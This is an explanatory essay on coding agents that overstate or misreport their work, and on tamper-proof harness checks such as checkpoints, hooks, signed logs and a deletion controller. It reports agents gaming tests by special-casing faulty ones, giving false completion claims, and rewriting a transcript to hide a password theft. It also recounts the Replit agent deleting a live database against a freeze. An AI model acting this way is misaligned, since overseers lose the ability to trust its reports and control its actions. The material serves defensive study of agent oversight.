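Current rewards may make coding agents overstate their work, but this remains a hypothesis. There is evidence of the effect in related systems. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, which trained a model to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. But in another experiment they cite, a fixed persuasive answer that contained nothing about the task won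 less than 1% of comparisons.

Yang and colleagues suggest testing an evaluator for this weakness by giving it the same record of work with three different reports: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate and one that is too cautious. The evaluator should give the work the same score in all three cases, and a separate score for the report should favour the accurate one. The cautious version matters because an agent penalised only for false claims could avoid them by leaving out real progress. Yang and colleagues also warn that training an agent against an imperfect detector of false claims may teach it to evade the detector.

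Intent is the hardest cause to establish, because the record has to show that the agent had the correct information and reported something else in order to create a false belief. The evidence would be stronger if, in repeated trials, the agent made false reports mainly when it expected nobody to check.

*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, contains a trace that meets part of this standard. In a security task, the agent had to confirm the result of a revocation but couldn't read the evidence. It then wrote a file that listed the revocation's status as unknown and the task as "completed", so it clearly had the information that contradicted its claim. But the researchers had inserted an instruction to report success, so the trace shows an agent knowingly misreporting when told to and isn't evidence that an agent would deceive anyone unprompted.

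The damage can be the same whatever the cause. If a backup contains no orders, the shop loses its orders whether the agent made a mistake, had learned to sound confident, or lied. The cause matters more afterwards, when the owner decides what to fix. A clearer error message may prevent a mistake from recurring, but it won't help if training rewards the agent for ignoring it.

Faked compliance can also do more damage than openly skipping the practice, because it may lead the owner to take a larger risk. In the earlier example of a table with 10,000 records, a dry run leaves a 1% chance of a wrong change, and a cap of 500 records keeps the expected loss to 5. The agent then reports that it has made a backup, which normally works nine times in ten. The owner lifts the cap to finish the job in one go, accepting an expected loss of 10 records. If the backup is empty, the expected loss is 100 records,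 20 times what it was with the cap and no backup.

### How often work reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues measured how often coding agents' reports contain false or unsupported claims. They randomly sampled conversations from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public projects. They took one report from each sampled conversation and compared its claims with the record of what the agent had done before writing it. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the record established, but not merely because a test was missing.

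Of the 435 reports in the sample, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. These included 57 reports with three or more.

To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers separately collected cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem. They classified 339 claims:

| Type of problem | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but had pushed the work to the wrong branch |
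| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | The agent claimed that a tool prints no closing message in a dry run, but the user had a dry run that showed one |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent placed a fix in a change that the project had accepted over an hour before the fix existed |

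The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two types.

In most of these examples, the agent did the work it reported. The agent that reported "Done" had combined the changes, run the tests and pushed a branch. Another agent tested a plugin with a simulated client, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the program would now start normally, but the program froze as soon as the user tried it. The equivalent in release practices would be a backup that exists but can't be restored, or a rollback that succeeded only on a test copy.

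All 339 claims came to light because a user objected. Fixing each case took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time, though half took less than six minutes. When an agent works alone, nobody objects, so a false claim may go unnoticed until something depends on it. A later session of the same agent may also read the report and build on it.

The researchers built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the record. Its instructions draw on the types of problem in the table. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

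| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1, an overall score that weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally | 93.06% | 80.42% |

FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and it was sometimes too strict. In one case it rejected a claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file. The researchers acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would inflate its scores.

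These figures cover work reports in general and don't measure faked backups or canaries. The 37.24% includes miscounted files as well as false claims about live systems, and most of the work was ordinary programming. The developers also chose to record and publish their sessions, so they may not be typical. Still, the study shows that agents often claim more than they have established, which gives an owner good reason to check a claimed backup.

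### Completion claims when nobody objects

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that worked with automatic feedback but no user to challenge them. The agents had to build new agents, improve existing ones or add features to them. The researchers compared each final report with the files, the commands and the feedback the agent had received. They counted a report as unsupported only if those records contradicted it.

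| Reports | New agents | Improved agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final reports written | 42 | 19 |
| Reports claiming completion | 23 | 17 |
| Reports contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 |
| Reports admitting partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Contradictions among those admissions | 0 | 0 |

The records contradicted 9 of the 61 reports, or 15%. All nine were among the 40 that claimed completion, so the records contradicted nearly a quarter of those. The 15% isn't comparable to the 37% in SWE-chat, because Yang and colleagues also counted claims that merely went beyond the evidence.

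None of the 21 reports that admitted a shortfall was contradicted. An owner might reasonably trust such a report more, but with only 21 reports, the true rate of contradiction could be as high as 13%.

In four of the six unsupported reports about new agents, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, claimed that its final program produced the required output in both examples, but the final file differed from every version it had run. A canary release has the same problem if its code changes halfway through. Comparing checksums would have shown that the delivered file was not the one tested.

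Another agent ignored the results of its tests. Qwen3.6 called its web-research program complete and validated, and said all its citations worked. One round earlier, the evaluator had given the program 5 out of 100 on both examples and reported no matching citations.

Returning to an earlier version can also make a report wrong. In one run, the test system kept the third version of an agent's work because later versions had scored lower. The final report credited the program with a safer way of writing files that existed only in the fourth version. An operator who rolls back a release may likewise believe a fix is still in place when the rollback has removed it.

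Agents added features to existing programs, and in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered anything, the modified program itself reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. One program reported that it had applied a change exactly once when it hadn't applied it at all.

### The Replit deletion

A false report can also hide a safeguard that works, as in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database. According to Fortune, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to live systems, but the agent was evidently still able to make them.

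In a 19 July post quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent sooner. Trying to restore the data into a separate database would have shown whether it could be recovered, without further risk.

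The published evidence suggests that the agent was mistaken when it said the data was gone. Replit's spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" the answer, and that the company had since made it search Replit's documentation before answering such questions. Replit had a commercial interest in that explanation, but the explanation fits the facts, because the false claim made the agent's earlier error look worse. The Stack's *vibe coding ceo deletes production database* quotes a description of the rollback feature that includes database changes but refers to the "development environment". The agent could have taken that to exclude a live database, though none of these accounts shows that it did.

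The agent's apology is weaker evidence. The agent admitted to "panicking" when its queries returned nothing, and to breaking explicit instructions. But a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and this one had just given a confident but false account of the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent.

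Lemkin recovered his data because he tested the agent's false claim that a rollback wouldn't work. An unattended agent working from the same error would have had no reason to try the rollback, and might have started rebuilding the database from scratch.

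## How can compliance be checked without a second person?

When an agent works alone, a program could run the test that Lemkin ran by hand, provided the agent can't change the program or its results. This suggests the testable claim that a lone agent needs a second mechanism whose records it can't alter, but not a second person.

In proof-carrying code, a method from 1997, an untrusted producer supplies a certificate with its program, and a small separate checker verifies the certificate. The checker can be much simpler than the producer, just as a script can compare two row counts without analyzing the change. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) cites this method and describes a harness built on a similar principle.

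An agent's own report is a poor substitute for a second person's check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an analysis of 1,750 runs in which one model submitted work in every trial, but only 44% of its trials passed an outside check. It therefore treats an agent's report as a sign that an attempt is ready for checking, and requires independently observed evidence before the work is marked complete.

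### What counts as evidence for each practice?

Evidence of compliance is strong if it comes from outside the agent and would have looked different if the practice had failed. A backup file is weak evidence because the file can exist even if the backup is empty.

| Practice | The agent's claim | Weak evidence | Strong evidence | What strong evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | "I previewed the change and it was right" | The agent's report contains a preview | The harness ran the preview on the live target, and a script compared the listed objects with the owner's request | Effects the tool can't model, and mistakes in the request |
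| Backup | "I backed up the data" | A file exists | A copy restored elsewhere has matching counts and checksums | Data that nobody chose to include, and later loss of the backup |
| Rollback | "I can undo this" | A written plan exists | A timed trial on a copy, including data written by the new version, ended with the right records | Emails, payments and customers' activity during a real rollback |
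| Staged rollout | "The canary was healthy" | A status page shows "passed" | Separate failure counts for each version, with the canary's checksum, were within the limit before the release widened | Rare or delayed faults |
| Limit on blast radius | "I can't exceed the limit" | The limit appears in a prompt or script | The system refused when the agent's own login tried to exceed the limit on test data | Other logins, and harm from many permitted actions |

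The evidence must also apply to the work being checked. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* ties each verdict to the version of the work, the version of the checker and the environment in which the check ran. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) proposes linking such records in a chain that breaks if a claimed test result has no matching test run.

Even an independent log can leave out something important. The filter in Dhuri's experiment recorded the method and path of each request but not its body, so the evidence that one blocked request carried an administrator's token from a backup file came from the agent's own transcript. Before the agent starts, the owner should decide what the log must contain.

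### Letting the harness perform the step

The harness can save files without relying on the agent to do so. Several coding tools do this with checkpoints, but they save different things. The details for Claude Code come from Anthropic, those for Gemini CLI from Google's *Checkpointing*, and those for Cline and Hermes from Wu and colleagues, who ran experiments on restored agents and surveyed 12 checkpoint systems.

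| Tool | On by default? | When it saves | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | Before each user prompt | Files changed by its editing tools |
| Gemini CLI | No | Before an editing tool changes a file | All project files |
| Cline | Yes | After file changes and terminal commands | All files in the workspace |
| Hermes | No | Before file edits and commands it recognises as destructive | Project files of up to 10 MB each |

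Claude Code's checkpoints don't track files changed by shell commands, so rewinding won't bring back a file that the agent deleted with `rm`. They also usually miss edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts), by other sessions and by the user. Rewinding skips symbolic and hard links. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last snapshot. Anthropic says checkpoints don't replace version control.

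If an unattended agent works for hours from one prompt, its session would have only one checkpoint, and going back to it would discard the good edits along with the bad one.

Gemini CLI has two ways to undo changes. Its `/restore` command returns all project files to a saved snapshot. Google's *Rewind* describes a separate command that reverses only changes made by the agent's editing tools, not manual edits or changes made through the shell. Shell commands don't trigger a snapshot, so the latest one may be old. The snapshots are stored in the user's home directory, so a command that erases that directory would delete them too.

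None of these checkpoints restores a database at another company. *Planarian* compares nine earlier systems. Only two fully cover changes in outside services, and neither of those fully covers local files and running programs.

A step the harness performs can also fail unnoticed. Tabnine warns that checkpointing in its coding tool "will silently fail" without Git. A harness should therefore restore a test file from its checkpoint before the agent starts.

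### Refusing the change until evidence exists

The harness can instead block a risky command until the required evidence exists. Claude Code supports this with hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points, such as before each use of a tool. A hook could check for a recent restore test and block a deletion if it finds none. According to Anthropic, a hook can block a command even when the user has switched off permission prompts.

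A Claude Code hook blocks an action by exiting with code 2. If its script crashes with most other codes, Claude Code shows an error and normally lets the action proceed, so a typo in the script could disable the safeguard. To block the action instead, an owner has to set `onFailure` to "block".

An agent that can edit the settings files could switch off the hooks in them. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* says that ordinary settings can't disable hooks in managed settings, which an administrator controls. A solo owner could act as the administrator and run the agent under an account without administrator rights.

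Hooks are better at preventing an action than at making an agent finish its work. A hook can stop an agent from ending its turn until the agent has, say, removed temporary files. But Claude Code overrides the hook after it blocks the agent from stopping eight times in a row, if the agent uses no tools in between.

The order of events can matter as much as whether they happened. A restore test doesn't cover changes made to the data after it ran. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that records which earlier events each action may depend on. The owner writes rules about that history, such as refusing a protected request that lacks an approval. A similar rule could refuse a deletion unless a restore test has been run since the last write.

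Simpler rules help as well. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) blocks edits to any file the agent hasn't read in the current session, and uses a checksum to detect changes made by someone else.

### Comparing the state before and after

Comparing the system before and after a job can reveal damage no matter which command caused it. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, lists every row the agent added, deleted or changed. Each task specifies the expected changes and their number, and the agent scores zero on the task if it makes any other change. *ComplexMCP* (2026) similarly counts changes to anything that should have stayed the same.

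Both tests use isolated systems, but in a live shop customers place orders while the agent works, so comparing the whole database would raise false alarms. The owner can limit the comparison to records that existed at the start and that nobody else should be changing.

A comparison detects damage only after it has happened, so the comparison is safest on a copy or inside a database transaction that the harness can still cancel.

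### Truthgate: checking agents against a record they can't edit

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested the value of such a record on programming tasks that an agent couldn't complete honestly.

The pilot used Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model running on a local computer. Each task contained a faulty function and two tests that contradicted each other. A host machine outside the agent's control logged the agent's file changes and reran the original tests. In 36 runs, the agent reported failure 23 times. In the other 13, it claimed to be done but disclosed the problem, so Ghosh found no hidden failures.

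A checker needs both the record and the report to decide whether an agent hid something. In nine runs, the agent appeared from the record alone to have made a false claim, because it had changed the contradictory test and then declared the work done. But the agent mentioned the change in all nine reports.

Finding no hidden failures in 36 runs is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 8%, or one in every 12 or 13. If only the 13 claims of completion count, the upper limit is about 21%. The pilot also can't show how larger models behave, or whether a model hides failures when the contradiction is harder to see. Its tasks didn't involve backups or rollbacks.

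For the main study, Ghosh used Impossible-LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming tasks with altered tests. Half of the impossible versions had one test that required a wrong answer, and the other half had tests that contradicted each other, so any pass was by definition a cheat.

The agent worked in a container without network access. A program on the host signed a record of every tool call, so later changes to the record would be detectable. After the container stopped, the host copied the files and ran hidden tests on the copy.

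Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). The models cheated by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case. No model passed the half of the tasks that had contradictory tests, so Sonnet's rate on the other half was 43%.

One extra sentence in the prompt greatly reduced Sonnet's cheating on the same 60 tasks:

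| What the added sentence told the agent | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 |

Honest passes on unaltered tasks hardly changed. The plain instruction had the lowest count, so fear of being caught may not explain the effect.

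Ghosh then checked whether cheating would move to a place that seemed private. The test gave Sonnet an extra tool and falsely told it that nobody recorded or reviewed the tool's use. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it had the notice but not the extra tool, and 24 when it had no notice. It never used the extra tool to write a cheat.

Asking for a report also helped, as the agents then admitted the special case in all 55 cheats from this part of the study. Before the harness made that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats. The request invited them to include anything the user should know, so a narrower question might produce fewer admissions. An owner can easily add a similar open request at the end of every session.

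A language model acting as judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the host's record caught 27. Each flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. The rules couldn't recognise every special case in the code, but the record showed events that left no trace in the final files. In three runs, Sonnet replaced a failing test with one that always passed, ran it, and restored the original, so comparing the files before and after would have shown no change to the test.

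Ghosh also showed why the agent must not control the record. A scripted agent read a fake password, sent it out and then rewrote its own transcript. A simple keyword check, standing in for a judge, read that transcript and missed the theft, but the signed record still contained the calls that read and sent the password. When Ghosh removed those entries, the signed record failed verification.

In 40 runs where Sonnet could have edited its transcript, it never did, but it also never looked at the folder. These runs are weak evidence of what an agent would do if it noticed the opportunity.

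The study supports the claim about a second mechanism, but Ghosh concludes that a protected record of what happened is evidence for a judge to read and doesn't replace one. The best judge in the study was another model. That model was Sonnet 5.5 itself, and all the agents in the main study came from the same developer, so the judge might miss more elsewhere.

### Does the mechanism bring back an organization?

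I think the strongest objection to the claim is that someone has to build the mechanism, hold its keys, decide what it accepts and repair it. If a colleague or supplier does this, the agent isn't really alone, and the mechanism is a change board implemented in software.

Anthropic's managed hooks are meant for administrators of organizations. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee FORGE's decisions only if the rules faithfully represent what the user wants. Ghosh acknowledges that outsiders must trust that the signing keys stayed on the host.

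Mechanisms also need maintenance. *Bounded Loops* (2026) explains that as a project changes, a check can become too strict, which leads someone to complain. It can also silently stop catching errors, even though its own code hasn't changed. The paper predicts that silent failures are more common but hasn't yet tested this. Ghosh's own scoring program failed silently by counting a failed test as passed when it ran together with a successful command. Ghosh found the fault only by reading the signed records.

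Unlike a reviewer, the person who builds the safeguards doesn't have to be present for each change, and can be the operator at an earlier time. For example, a shop owner can set up protected backups on Sunday and work on Monday with a login that can't delete them. The check depends on whoever makes the change being unable to alter the evidence at that moment.

Some maintenance of the checks can be automated. A scheduled job can give each check a deliberately bad case, such as an empty backup, and block all changes if the check accepts it. *Bounded Loops* proposes replaying a fixed set of cases as the project changes, to see whether the check still catches as many of them as before.

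This reply still requires trusting whoever wrote the rules. A software agent always has an owner, and a mechanism that the agent built and can still change would add little assurance. The claim therefore holds only in a narrower form, which is that nobody else has to take part during the change as long as someone set up and tested the mechanism beforehand.

### A worked example: deleting 10,000 old records

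Suppose the shop has 60,000 orders, and its owner wants an agent to delete the roughly 10,000 that closed before 2019. The owner first writes a small program, the controller, which holds the only login that can delete orders. The agent can read the database and send requests to the controller. The controller records every step in a log hosted by another provider, using a login that can only add entries.

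The owner also writes down the rule for deletion. An order must have closed before 1 January 2019 and have no open claim, and the total must be between 9,500 and 10,500. The controller carries out six steps and moves on only when it has the evidence itself:

| Step | Evidence required | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the agent's query and save the order numbers with a checksum | 10,000 orders, all of which pass the owner's rule in a separate query | The total is out of range or any order fails the rule |
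| 2. Back up the database to another provider | Row counts and checksums from the same moment as the backup | The backup reports an error or finishes suspiciously fast |
| 3. Restore the backup elsewhere | 60,000 orders, including all those on the list, with matching checksums | Any figure differs |
| 4. Delete the listed orders from the restored copy, then put them back | Only orders and their item lines change, and the original checksums return | Another table changes or a checksum differs |
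| 5. Delete the live orders in batches of 1, 99 and 400, then 500 at a time | The number deleted equals the batch size, and a test purchase works | A count differs, or a check fails or gives no result |
| 6. Compare the live database with the list | No listed order remains, and the 50,000 others are all present | Any other order is missing |

If the agent searches by the date an order was placed instead of the date it closed, step 1 exposes the mistake through the owner's rule. If deleting an order also deletes a customer's loyalty points, step 4 reveals this on the copy. The agent can't skip the restore test by claiming to have done it, because the controller accepts only a result it produced itself.

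In step 5, each deletion applies the owner's rule again, in case an order has changed since step 1. The controller counts the deleted orders inside a transaction and makes the deletion permanent only if the count is right.

Suppose the first eight batches remove 3,000 orders. A customer then opens a warranty claim on an order in the ninth batch, so the database finds only 499 orders to delete instead of 500. The controller cancels the transaction, leaves all 500 in place and stops. The agent can read the reason but can't edit the list. If it proposes a new list of the 6,999 remaining orders that still qualify, the controller rejects that too, because the total is below the 9,500 minimum. The job waits for the owner, and the shop keeps running with the remaining 7,000 old orders.

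Every step would succeed even if the owner's rule were wrong. If the shop had promised ten-year guarantees, for example, it might discover the mistake only when a customer made a claim, so the owner should keep the backup for a while after step 6. But if the purpose was to erase personal data, the job isn't finished until the backup is deleted too, so the controller should schedule its deletion for a fixed date.
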